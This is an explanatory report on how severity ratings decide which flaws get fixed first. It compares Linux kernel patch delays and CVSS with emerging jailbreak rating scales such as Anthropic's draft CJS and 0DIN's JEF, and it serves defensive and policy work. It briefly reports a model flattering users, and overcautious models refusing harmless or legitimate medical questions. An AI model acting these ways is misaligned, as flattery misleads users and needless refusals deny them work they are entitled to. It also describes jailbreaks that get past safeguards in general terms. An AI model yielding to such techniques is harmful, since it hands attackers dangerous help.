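# Ranking fixes to deployed AI models by severity, and the exposure left by deferred fixes

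## Severity ratings, patches and the ways to fix a deployed model

A severity rating is a label or score for how much harm a software flaw could do. Software vendors use these ratings to decide which flaws to fix first, and AI developers have begun to rate flaws in their models similarly. Suppose a vendor learns of two flaws in one product on the same day. It rates one critical and ships a fix that week. It rates the other minor and leaves it for the next scheduled release, or the one after that. The wait does little harm if the ratings are right, but if the minor flaw turns out to let an attacker in, everyone who runs the product has been open to attack for the whole wait.

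In *Security impact ratings considered harmful* (2009), Arnold, Abbott and colleagues used the records of Linux, a widely used operating system, to argue that vendors leave systems open to serious attack when they put off updates that seem unimportant for security. They urged vendors to deliver fixes for all publicly known bugs promptly, however unimportant the bugs seem.

Whether the argument carries over to deployed AI models depends partly on how those models are fixed. A model has no single equivalent of a patch. Its developer can change the model or the systems around it in at least five places, and these changes differ greatly in speed and side effects.

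### How an operating-system patch reaches a machine

A patch is a change to installed software that fixes a security problem, fixes an ordinary malfunction or adds a feature. Programmers write the patch, then a distributor packages it and sends it out. Microsoft does both for Windows. A large community of developers writes patches for the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, and firms such as Red Hat package and distribute them for their own versions of Linux. Home computers often install patches automatically, but in an organisation the people who run the machines are usually responsible for installing them.

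That last stretch is long. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022) divides it into steps: administrators rank the patch against other waiting patches, schedule it, download it, check that it is genuine, test it, install it, often restart the machine, and confirm that the change took effect. If the patch causes problems, they may have to uninstall it or restore the earlier version from a backup.

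Administrators have a reason to delay patches. Installing quickly shortens the time attackers have, but it raises the chance that an untested patch will break something the organisation needs. Souppaya and Scarfone recommend trying each patch on a small group of machines first and widening the rollout if nothing goes wrong. In an emergency, that trial can be cut to minutes or hours. Routine patches are less urgent, and organisations often postpone and neglect them. But new patches depend on older ones, so an organisation that skipped routine updates has to work through the backlog before it can install an urgent one. Deferring patches therefore delays urgent fixes even when none of the deferred patches mattered for security.

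### CVE entries, CVSS scores and vendor labels

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) entry gives a publicly known vulnerability a number, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. The number doesn't indicate severity. Someone must decide that a bug is a vulnerability before it gets a number, which is difficult for an operating system. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs* page, almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, but this is often not evident when developers fix it. The kernel team now assigns numbers liberally as a precaution.

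The severity rating comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An analyst answers a fixed set of questions about the flaw: whether an attacker can reach it over a network, how difficult the attack is, what privileges it needs, whether a victim has to do something first, and how badly the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability would suffer. A formula turns the answers into a number from 0 to 10. NIST, the US standards agency, runs the National Vulnerability Database, where many administrators look up these scores. For the current versions of CVSS, its *Vulnerability Metrics* lists scores up to 3.9 as Low, 4.0 to 6.9 as Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as High, and 9.0 and above as Critical. NIST warns that CVSS measures severity, not risk.

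A bug's severity score depends heavily on how well the analyst understands the bug. In Red Hat's *Severity ratings*, a flaw that lets an ordinary local user crash the kernel typically scores 5.5, and one that lets the same user take full control typically scores 7.8. A memory error that seems only to cause a crash can belong in the higher group if someone finds a way to control what it does. Severity also varies between machines. Nossum's *Assessing security vulnerabilities* points out that the same kernel patch can fix a completely benign bug on one machine and a bug that gives an attacker complete control on another.

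Vendors also publish plainer labels with advice for customers. Microsoft's *Security Update Severity Rating System* recommends that customers apply Critical updates immediately, apply Important ones at the earliest opportunity, consider applying Moderate ones, and "evaluate whether to apply" Low ones. Red Hat uses its own four labels to decide which flaws to fix first, and offers them to customers for scheduling upgrades. A low label can therefore lead the vendor to write a fix later and the customer to install it later.

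Since April 2026, NIST has promptly added severity scores and other details only to CVE entries that meet its priority criteria. It could not keep up with submissions, which rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, even though it processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025 (NIST, 2026). Entries that don't meet the criteria go into a category named "lowest priority", which NIST concedes may contain some high-impact flaws.

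### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, so that it produces something its developer meant to block. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones. A minor jailbreak gets the model to comply only with requests that the developer was blocking as a precaution, while a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviours.

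Unlike an ordinary software bug, a jailbreak usually cannot be fixed by correcting a faulty line of code, because a model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully proof against jailbreaks. Fixing a jailbreak normally means making it fail much more often. After Anthropic repaired its Fable 5 model in June 2026, for example, the reported technique failed in over 99% of cases.

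Existing severity rating systems mostly don't cover jailbreaks. In its rules for AI models, for example, Red Hat counts a flaw as a security vulnerability if it harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. It classifies harmful content that does none of this as an "AI safety" issue, not a vulnerability. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the industry had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, and it soon published its own draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity.

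### Five places to fix a deployed model

The fastest fix is account enforcement. The developer suspends a user, ends a session or restricts a group of customers. The change takes effect almost immediately and is easy to reverse. It does not alter the model itself, so a jailbreak still works for everybody else. A banned user may also return under another name, which is partly why *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends identity checks for users with special access. In the extreme case, a developer can withdraw the model altogether. On 12 June 2026, after a jailbreak report, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and a sister model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users, and Fable 5 did not return to general use until 1 July.

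The next fastest fix is to change the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. Rewriting it can take only hours. When an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, the company's first remedy was a new system prompt, which it rolled out overnight, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recorded. A system prompt can change tone, emphasis and anything else the model will do on instruction, and the developer can undo a change by restoring the old text. But a new prompt removes none of the model's knowledge or abilities, and a skilled user may be able to talk the model out of following it. Small changes in wording can also have broad effects. An OpenAI employee said that the original prompt had altered the model's behaviour in unintended ways.

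A safety classifier is a separate AI system that screens a model's inputs or outputs and blocks what looks dangerous. The developer can adjust the classifier by moving its threshold or by retraining it on new examples. Moving the threshold widens or narrows what Anthropic calls the safety margin, the range of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks to be surer of catching harmful ones. Anthropic finished retraining the classifier for Fable 5 within eighteen days of the government's order, but the product was offline and officials were waiting, so fixing a jailbreak that the company rated minor would presumably take longer. Because the underlying model stays unchanged, the developer can restore the old classifier if the new one misfires. A stricter classifier inconveniences harmless users, and Anthropic acknowledged that the improved one would flag more benign requests during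 routine coding and debugging.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, and it changes the model's weights. Developers seldom publish how long a corrective round takes, but days to weeks is a reasonable guess, including time to collect examples and test the result. In principle, fine-tuning can change any behaviour, including some that nobody meant to change. The Frontier Model Forum reports that current safety training modifies surface behaviour without altering the underlying capabilities, and that a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo it. If safety training goes too far, the model declines legitimate medical questions.

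A developer cannot simply remove one correction from a model's weights. The practical way to undo an update is to restore the entire previous version, which also brings back every fault the update had fixed. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on 25 April, began withdrawing it on 28 April, and had returned users to an earlier version by 2 May.

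Training a new model is the slowest fix and usually takes months. It is also the best opportunity to change what the model learns, for instance by removing dangerous material from the training data. Removing data has limits, because the Frontier Model Forum notes that the same biological data can help with vaccines and with making pathogens more dangerous, and that a model may reassemble missing knowledge from harmless pieces. The developer can return to the old model for as long as it keeps that model running. Some jailbreaks may be hard to fix without changes this deep. Under Anthropic's draft scale, raters can raise the severity of a jailbreak that exploits a fundamental capability and will take a long time to patch.

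Developers combine these repairs, using a quick one while they prepare a slower one. After OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* promised further work on training techniques, system prompts and guardrails. Souppaya and Scarfone describe the same pattern in ordinary software, where an emergency mitigation covers a flaw until a patch is ready, and they advise organisations to set and enforce a schedule for replacing mitigations with patches. The advice seems apt for models, because developers are under less pressure to correct the model once a classifier blocks the prompts in a report.

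### Who receives the fix

Most people use hosted models, which run on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls. The developer changes the model centrally and users install nothing, so a fix doesn't have to wait for thousands of separate administrators, the slowest part of patching an operating system. Fixes can still be delayed because a developer may release a change in stages and because large cloud platforms resell the same model. When Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on 1 July, the company could promise only to restore it on the platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as quickly as possible.

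Business customers often stay on one version of a model because they have tuned and tested their own software against it. If the developer corrects a fault by fine-tuning and releases the fix in a new version, these customers keep the fault until they switch or the developer retires the old version. Account enforcement and classifiers can still protect the old version, since its requests pass through systems that the developer controls. This protection takes some upkeep, because the classifiers that need the least computation, called probes, read a model's internal activity, and developers generally have to retrain them for each new version.

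Open-weight models are especially hard to fix because anyone can download the weights and run them privately. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot recall copies already downloaded, and anyone with a copy can run it without a classifier or fine-tune away the safety training. Unpatched computers present a loosely similar problem, but a computer's owner generally wants the security patch and just delays installing it, while someone who means to misuse a model prefers the version without the fix.

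### Safety fixes, general fixes and exposure

A safety fix is a change to a model or its safeguards that the developer makes because it has recognised a risk of misuse or some other danger. A general fix corrects a fault that nobody had recognised as a safety risk when the developer scheduled the work, so it may fix a dangerous vulnerability without anyone knowing. The equivalents for an operating system are security updates and ordinary bug fixes.

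In February 2001, the maintainers of sudo, a Unix program that lets chosen users run commands with an administrator's powers, released a fix for a bug that could crash the program. One security expert analysed the bug in detail and judged an exploit "highly unlikely". Arnold and colleagues recount that in November 2001 an exploit became public that used the bug to gain full control of a machine.

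The overnight change to GPT-4o's system prompt is a fair example from AI. The employee who announced it said it would fix "glazing", slang for excessive flattery, which sounds like mere bad manners. Within days OpenAI wrote that the same behaviour could raise concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky conduct. The comparison with sudo is imperfect, because some people at OpenAI may have had those dangers in mind from the start, and the company did not delay the fix.

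A deferred fix is one that the developer knows to be necessary, or has already written, but puts off because of a low rating. What deferral costs is exposure: the time during which someone can exploit a known but unfixed flaw, weighted by the harm the flaw allows. In the simplest case, where the harm per day is constant,

exposure = harm per day × days until the fix takes effect.

In a hypothetical example, a critical flaw that allows 10 units of harm a day and is fixed in two days adds 20 units of exposure. A minor flaw that allows 1 unit a day and is fixed after 90 days adds 90. If the minor flaw was misrated and allows 10 units a day, the same delay adds 900.

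How long users stay exposed to a flaw depends on how they access the model. On a hosted model, exposure ends for nearly everyone when the developer applies the fix. Customers who stay on a specific older version may remain exposed for weeks or months longer, and anyone who never replaces a downloaded copy remains exposed indefinitely.

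## What the written rating rules say to fix first

Low-rated flaws usually wait longest, so the rating rules largely determine where exposure builds up. Several organisations have published rules for rating jailbreaks, or criteria for which reports they will review. These documents are good evidence of what a developer intends to fix first, but they don't show what it does, since it may fix a low-rated jailbreak the same week or leave a high-rated one for months.

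### The four axes of Cyber Jailbreak Severity

Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026 so that developers and governments could discuss jailbreaks in consistent terms. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a review in a security newsletter, lists Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the partners helping to draft the scale. It has five levels: None (CJS-0, also called Informational), Low (CJS-1), Medium (CJS-2), High (CJS-3) and Critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

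A rater scores the jailbreak on four axes. One is capability gain, which is how far a successful jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools and information they already have, such as vulnerability scanners and public collections of attack code. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, where misuse would have severe consequences. The score falls if the model produces many candidate answers and only an expert can pick out the ones that work, because the attacker still has to supply the judgement.

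Breadth is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack a technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0. Anthropic reasons that a broad technique lets an attacker repeat an attack at scale, and is more likely to cover every step of a multi-step attack.

Ease of weaponization measures how little effort someone who knows a jailbreak technique needs to run an attack with it. A jailbreak scores high if it works on the first or second try and low if it needs skilled prompting and many retries. Skill here means skill at handling language models, which Anthropic distinguishes from skill at hacking. A jailbreak that is very hard to operate could still be valuable to expert hackers, and one that is trivial to operate could help only novices.

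Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get the technique. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes a range from techniques that are already public, to those an ordinary round of adversarial testing might find, to those that might take specialist work to find. A public technique gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, gets 0.

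The rater adds the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level. Adding scores on an exponential scale amounts to multiplying the things they measure. If each point meant a doubling of the danger, two more points for breadth and one more for ease of weaponization would make a jailbreak eight times as dangerous. But unlike a product, a sum can be above zero when one of its parts is zero, so a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new could still collect points for being broad, easy and public. To prevent this, Anthropic has a separate rule that if capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0.

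The provisional level is also a floor. Raters can move the final level up at their discretion, but never down. Anthropic lists three reasons for moving it up and allows for others:

- The jailbreak has produced something that demands a response by itself, such as a critical and hard-to-find vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
- No near-term mitigation exists, because the jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability.
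- The jailbreak links up with other open findings, and the combined risk is materially worse.

The draft accounts for how long a flaw will stay open only in the reason about mitigation. The rest concerns the harm the flaw could do, which is half of what determines exposure. To apply the reason about linked findings, a developer has to keep track of its minor findings, because it can't otherwise spot a dangerous combination.

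Letting raters raise a score but not lower it is a sensible precaution against underrating a serious flaw, but it helps only when the rater suspects the score is too low. The expert who misjudged the sudo bug would have had no reason to raise it.

Anthropic's worked examples cover the two ends of the scale. According to Mitchell, a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. An example of SQL injection, a well-known attack on databases, is rated CJS-0 when it comes straight from common tutorials.

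The newsletter Resilient Cyber points out that none of the axes covers what the jailbroken model is connected to. The same technique is a nuisance on a customer-service chatbot but potentially a disaster on a model that can operate a company's production systems on its own. CVSS base scores have a similar gap, which the people who run each system are supposed to fill in. The newsletter predicts that most organisations won't fill in the gap for jailbreaks, just as they don't for CVSS.

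### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Capability gain is relative to other tools, so a jailbreak's score can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a widely used Java logging component. The flaw became public in December 2021.

Anthropic scores three hypothetical cases in which a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell. The model does essentially the same thing each time. Two cases are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model could find the flaw, so the jailbreak gives an attacker something new and rates as more severe. The other case is set in the present, when every scanner detects Log4Shell, so capability gain is zero, the scoring stops, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

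There is a good argument for scoring this way. Defenders need to find vulnerabilities to fix them, and if attackers can already find a flaw with free tools, a model that refuses to look for it mostly hinders defenders. Anthropic applies the same reasoning when it decides what Fable 5 should block. It treats finding a vulnerability as high-risk if other widely available models cannot find it and low-risk if they can. A request can therefore move from high-risk to low-risk because a competitor has released a better model.

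The argument is weaker for activities with little defensive use. For example, Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to block all requests for help with ransomware, whether or not other models would give it. But a jailbreak that extracted only ransomware code attackers could easily get elsewhere would have zero capability gain and rate CJS-0. It would get the lowest priority for a fix even though it defeats a safeguard where Anthropic is strictest. That may be right if the code adds nothing, but the rating relies on the rater knowing what attackers can already get.

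A moving baseline can also hide an industry-wide rise in the help available to attackers. Suppose five developers each release a model slightly more capable than the last, and each compares its jailbreaks with what the other four models can do. Every jailbreak might score low even as that help steadily increases. The draft's description of capability gain leaves unclear whether "existing tools" include what a rival's model will do only when jailbroken. If they do, a technique that works on every major model could rate lower than one that works on a single model, because each developer could count the other jailbroken models as existing tools.

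Developers have not settled which baseline to use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) described the "baselining challenge" as an open question that might benefit from a common approach. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also used a baseline for security in a sample safety framework based on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under that framework, certain protections against theft of a model's weights apply only if the model is at least as capable as some open-weight model on the market, so they would lapse once open-weight models had overtaken it.

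### Low-rated jailbreaks on stronger models

Severity can fall over time, as with Log4Shell, but it can also rise, which is more worrying for anyone who defers fixes.

Suppose a researcher reports a jailbreak that makes a small model attempt to write attack code. The attempts are no better than what free tools produce, so the capability gain is zero and the finding is correctly rated CJS-0. The developer reasonably leaves it unfixed. A year later, the developer releases a much stronger model that writes attack code at an expert's level, and the old jailbreak still works on it. The same technique might now score 4 for capability gain.

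A jailbreak can become dangerous because the model behind it improves, so even an accurate rating can become outdated. Software bugs that turn out to be serious, like the sudo bug, were usually dangerous from the start, and only people's understanding of them changed. A model upgrade can greatly increase exposure. The minor flaw in the earlier example adds 90 units over 90 days, but if a stronger model arrives on day 30 and the flaw then allows 10 units a day, the total is 630.

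Anthropic's rule for zero capability gain makes such cases harder to catch. Scoring stops there, so a CJS-0 finding gets no score for breadth, ease of weaponization or discoverability. The developer could use those scores to decide which old techniques to try first on a new model. A simple, public technique that works on dozens of tasks is worth retesting whenever capabilities jump, but under the draft it can get the same label as one that nobody will use.

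The draft does not require anyone to rescore a finding, either when a new model launches or after a fixed period. Anthropic says it measures capability gain against the tools of the day, which implies that a score reflects the date it was given, but it does not say when a score expires. It is also unclear how a later assessment would interact with the floor. The Log4Shell example suggests that a new assessment can give a lower level than an old one, although a rater may not lower the level within a single assessment.

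Other safeguards could catch an old jailbreak on a new model. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member firm has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Under such frameworks, a developer assesses a model's capabilities and adds safeguards once the model crosses a set threshold. METR's sample framework also calls for a review at least once a year, or whenever something material changes. A careful developer would presumably test each new model against known jailbreaks as part of this work, since that takes little effort. But these provisions cover the model or the framework as a whole, and none requires anyone to reopen the low-rated findings.

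### Other scales

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system, modelled on CVSS, that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These criteria closely match three of the four axes in Anthropic's draft. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all belong to the Forum, so the large developers may be settling on one approach. They have a practical use for it because the Forum's members already exchange security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, according to its *Progress Update*.

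0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks of many companies' models, ranks them quite differently. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a formula for its JEF score, which runs from 0 to 10. With each factor between 0 and 1, the formula is in effect

JEF score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors affected + 0.15 × models affected + 0.3 × flexibility across subjects + 0.3 × danger of the output).

Breadth across vendors and models makes up 40% of 0DIN's score. A jailbreak that works on every vendor's models gets 4 points whatever it produces, while one that scores nothing for breadth cannot get above 6, however flexible and dangerous it is. Anthropic's draft has no axis for the number of vendors affected, and under some readings of "existing tools" a shared weakness would lower the CJS level. The two scales can therefore rank the same two jailbreaks in opposite orders. 0DIN ranks techniques that threaten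 the whole industry, while Anthropic's draft measures what one jailbroken model adds to the tools attackers already have, so neither ranking is wrong.

The JEF score also does not depend on what other tools can do, so a rival's progress would not lower it. A stronger successor could still raise the score by producing more dangerous output.

0DIN's experience suggests that the harm shown in a report is a poor guide to the harm the technique can do. Its scoring tools originally covered four subjects: making methamphetamine, making nerve agents, reproducing the text of Harry Potter, and censorship of the Tiananmen Square massacre. After a year of sorting real submissions, 0DIN concluded that this left obvious gaps, because attackers apply techniques that work on one subject to others. In March 2026 it extended the tools to seven subjects, including fentanyl and anthrax. A method that extracts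 a drug recipe may later extract instructions for a biological weapon, so a developer that rated the drug report by its subject alone would miss the potential weapons problem.

0DIN also checks a model's response for the elements of a complete harmful answer, and accepts the submission for a bounty only if the response scores at least 70%. This minimum keeps out many weak submissions, but it may also turn away techniques that get a half-useful answer from today's model and would get a fully useful one from its successor.

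OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common flaws in web software, is preparing a broader scale called the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which had reached version 0.8 by the summer of 2026. It covers tampering with models, poisoned training data and misaligned agents as well as jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber argues that OWASP or a similar body should maintain the industry's jailbreak ratings, because companies lack credibility when they own the scale that measures their own products. The newsletter's author is a founding member of the OWASP project and acknowledges the bias. Software firms such as Red Hat and Microsoft do run their own scales, and customers use them. But customers can usually compare Red Hat's rating with a public CVSS score, and jailbreaks have no established equivalent.

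### Which reports developers accept

A rating scale matters only if a report reaches someone who applies it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) compared the main American developers and found that only Anthropic and OpenAI offered concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of these companies. "CBRN" below stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

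| Developer | Route for jailbreak reports | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Paid programme for CBRN | Researchers must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement; rubric unpublished |
| Anthropic | Unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Open to anyone; researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing |
| OpenAI | Paid programme for CBRN | Researchers must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement; rubric unpublished |
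| Google | Feedback button and legal complaint form inside the product | No way to describe the technique; no promise of action |
| Meta | Vulnerability programme excludes jailbreaks | None stated |
| SpaceXAI | An email address | Bounty programme excludes faults in the model |

The vulnerability programmes at Google, Meta and SpaceXAI concentrate on traditional security problems, such as stealing company data or getting into other users' accounts. Under those rules, tricking a chatbot into revealing another customer's records counts as a vulnerability, but tricking it into explaining a weapon is a "content issue", which the programmes exclude. Red Hat's rules for AI models make a similar distinction.

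Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that outside pressure, more than danger, explains the difference between Anthropic's two programmes. The timing fits, since the company opened its cyber programme after the US government's intervention over Fable 5, while its programme for weapons of mass destruction stayed closed. A more innocent explanation is that details of a biological weapon are more dangerous to circulate than most details of a cyberattack, so a developer has better reason to restrict them. That would justify keeping prompts and outputs secret, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the whole grading rubric.

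Many faults have no published severity rating. CJS covers only cyber jailbreaks. Anthropic excludes fraud, scams, cryptocurrency theft and cheating in games from its cyber classifiers, although separate classifiers block some of these. It also does not try to stop users from extracting its system prompts, which it publishes. Anthropic and OpenAI have rubrics for weapons-related jailbreaks, but outsiders cannot see them.

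The largest unrated group consists of faults that appear without a jailbreak. CJS starts from a technique for getting past a safeguard, so a rater has nothing to score when a model flatters its users, gives bad medical advice in response to an ordinary question, or refuses harmless requests. These faults get general fixes, the kind that Arnold and colleagues warned against deferring, and each developer schedules them however it likes. OWASP's scale may eventually cover a few of these faults, such as misaligned agents.

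### Developers as their own graders

Barton-Cooper and Gleave mainly object that developers rate their own flaws, often using rubrics that outsiders can't see. One company might put a jailbreak in its top severity class while another rates it as minor. They also argue that developers have a motive to give low ratings. Companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, and acknowledging a universal jailbreak undermines that claim. Fear of lawsuits may also encourage low ratings, since legal scholars have warned that a written record of a known risk could help someone prove negligence.

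The evidence that companies under-grade findings is weaker than the evidence that they have a motive to. Gleave reports from FAR.AI's own dealings that companies listen but dispute severity, choose their own timetable for updates and don't guarantee that they will act on a finding. Gleave has unusually good access, so this testimony is useful, but it doesn't show who was right about severity in those disputes. Researchers also have an incentive to rate their discoveries highly. Outsiders can't check either side because the rubrics and most of the findings are secret, which is a fair argument for publishing the rubrics even if every grade so far has been honest.

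Some of developers' reasons for the present arrangements are good. A non-disclosure agreement stops a researcher from publishing a working technique before the company has fixed the weakness it exploits. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that early publication is a serious danger, but they object to how long the agreements last and how much they cover. Anthropic's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks bars participants from discussing even resolved ones without permission. Such terms also leave it legally unclear whether a researcher may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

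Google gives a different reason, saying that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, noting that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both sides are partly right, because they seem to have different fixes in mind. Retraining a classifier can be quick, while changing the model itself is slower. But the need for long-term work is a poor reason to refuse reports in the meantime, because reports supply the examples for the quick fix and show which problems the slow one has to solve. Whereas Google excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme because they are hard to fix, Anthropic's draft makes a jailbreak with no near-term mitigation a candidate for a higher rating.

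Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that each developer publish a rubric detailed enough for a specialist in a field such as biosecurity to tell whether a finding qualifies as severe. A researcher who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. If the company overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision, which would appear in published statistics. This would make systematic under-grading visible for findings that researchers considered important enough to appeal, but it would be less helpful for flaws that researchers also thought minor.

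### Deadlines for reporting and deadlines for fixing

Anthropic's draft sets no deadline for fixing jailbreaks at any CJS level, even though a jailbreak rated Critical is several times as serious as one rated High. Microsoft's labels for ordinary software do come with advice on timing. For jailbreaks, the rating determines only the order of fixes, and each developer decides how quickly to make them.

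The law sets some deadlines, mainly for reporting. METR's sample framework includes timelines for reporting serious incidents, based on their severity. A later version, updated in November 2025, also draws on SB-53, California's law on transparency at frontier AI developers. METR cautions that the document may not fully comply with the rules it follows, so it serves only as a rough guide to what they require.

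An incident-reporting deadline starts when something has gone wrong, and the developer meets it by informing the authorities. To meet a deadline for a fix, the developer would have to change the model or its safeguards within a set time of learning about the flaw. A company could report every serious incident on time and still leave the jailbreak behind one of them unfixed for months. A low-rated jailbreak may never trigger a reporting duty if nobody is known to have misused it, although it could be adding exposure every day.

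Governments have set deadlines for fixing ordinary software, at least in their own offices. For years, US federal agencies had to install fixes by deadlines based largely on CVSS scores. Resilient Cyber reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has since replaced that approach with a decision procedure called SSVC, because CVSS leaves out factors such as whether attackers are using a flaw and whether the affected machine can be reached from outside. These rules bind the organisation that installs a patch, so they would be hard to apply to hosted models.

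Researchers have traditionally set another kind of deadline. Someone who finds a vulnerability in ordinary software typically tells the vendor privately and agrees to stay silent for a few months. The vendor has to fix the flaw before the researcher publishes, however severe it rated the flaw. An open-ended non-disclosure agreement removes that pressure. Anthropic's cyber programme keeps some of it, because researchers may publish after agreeing the timing with the company.

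Barton-Cooper and Gleave would restore the time limit through an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them by a common rubric, notify every affected developer at once and set a limited period of silence. It would also publish how long fixes took for each model, which they think could eventually support mandatory deadlines. They base the proposal on the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated vulnerability reports between researchers and software vendors since 1988. In July 2026 researchers at several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's existing process, but the tool still depends on developers choosing to respond.

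## What operating-system records show about deferred fixes

Linux is a good place to check whether low severity ratings leave systems exposed. Its developers publish every kernel fix with a date, so anyone can compare that date with the day somebody recognised the bug as a security hole. AI developers publish no record this complete of changes to their models.

Arnold and colleagues found that security holes often went unrecognised for weeks after the fix was public. Their evidence for this is good, but it doesn't show how likely an ordinary fix is to matter for security. Their advice to install every update promptly depends on that likelihood and on how burdensome each update is.

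### Late recognition in the kernel, 2006 to 2008

Arnold and colleagues studied all 218 Linux kernel flaws that entered the CVE catalogue between January 2006 and December 2008. For each flaw, they counted the days between the fix entering the kernel and the flaw getting a CVE number, which they called the impact delay. During this delay, the patch had made the bug public, but nobody had recorded it as a security hole. Getting a CVE number normally took less than one business day, but to be conservative they ignored delays under two weeks.

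| Impact delay | Flaws | Share of the 218 |
|---|---|---|
| More than two weeks | 56 | 25.7% |
| More than four weeks | 38 | 17.4% |
| More than eight weeks | 31 | 14.2% |

Late recognition was usually very late, since 31 of the 56 flaws in the top row took more than eight weeks.

They then checked how Red Hat, a leading vendor, had handled the 30 flaws with the longest delays. Of these, 24 affected kernels that Red Hat distributed, and it fixed none of them until after somebody had discovered the security consequences. Its customers therefore went without an existing fix for at least eight weeks in each case. This covers only one vendor and the most extreme delays, and the paper doesn't report how fast Red Hat shipped fixes it knew to be important. But the discoveries seem to have triggered the releases, because if Red Hat had been slow with everything, it would probably have shipped a few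 of the 24 fixes before anyone recognised the danger.

A bug has hidden impact while it is public but nobody has recognised its security consequences. On any given day in 2006, an attacker who could spot such bugs had between 4 and 11 to choose from in the kernel, and in 2007 between 6 and 16. These counts are too low because they include only bugs whose security consequences somebody had recognised by the end of 2008. This cutoff also makes the count fall to zero at the end of that year, whether or not the kernel still had such bugs.

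The date of a CVE number is an imperfect measure of when someone first recognized that a bug was dangerous. A developer may have understood the danger earlier but not requested a number, in which case the true delay was shorter. An attacker may have understood it long before anyone else. The date is a better guide to when vendors and administrators had a reason to hurry, which is what matters for deferred fixes.

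### From a published fix to an attack

A patch shows which lines of code changed, and a skilled reader can often work out from them what was wrong. Arnold and colleagues called each such bug potentially "an invaluable blueprint for attackers", and noted that attackers can even work from a compiled update, without the source code. A low severity rating leaves the flaw visible but gives users less reason to install the fix, so many machines stay vulnerable after the patch is public. The developer of a hosted AI model, by contrast, can change it without showing anybody what changed.

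To see how hard this would be to exploit, the researchers read through ordinary bug fixes for version 2.6.24 of the kernel, the first release of 2008. Within a few hours they found a fix from February 2008 that closed a serious security hole. It was described as a correction to how the kernel tracks files in memory, and it had been public for more than ten months without a CVE number. In a few more hours, using no new techniques, they wrote an exploit that gave any user of an affected machine full administrator privileges. Fedora 7, a popular Linux distribution, never shipped the fix, so all Fedora 7 machines stayed vulnerable until support ended in June 2008.

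This experiment shows that the search was easy for a group of MIT researchers who knew the kernel well. Their success rate is unknown because they didn't report how many fixes they had read.

Attackers had already done the same thing to Debian, one of the oldest and largest Linux distributions. On 19 November 2003 they broke into the project's servers through a kernel bug. A patch had been available since 24 September, but nobody had classified the bug as a security problem, and few people had installed the patch. An administrator noticed strange log messages, and Debian's security team then found and analysed the attackers' code. If the attackers had removed the evidence, people might have gone on thinking the bug was harmless. Arnold and colleagues think the attackers had probably used it on easier targets during the previous eight weeks. That is a guess, but the records do have a gap,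 since some bugs are recognised as security problems only because an attacker was careless.

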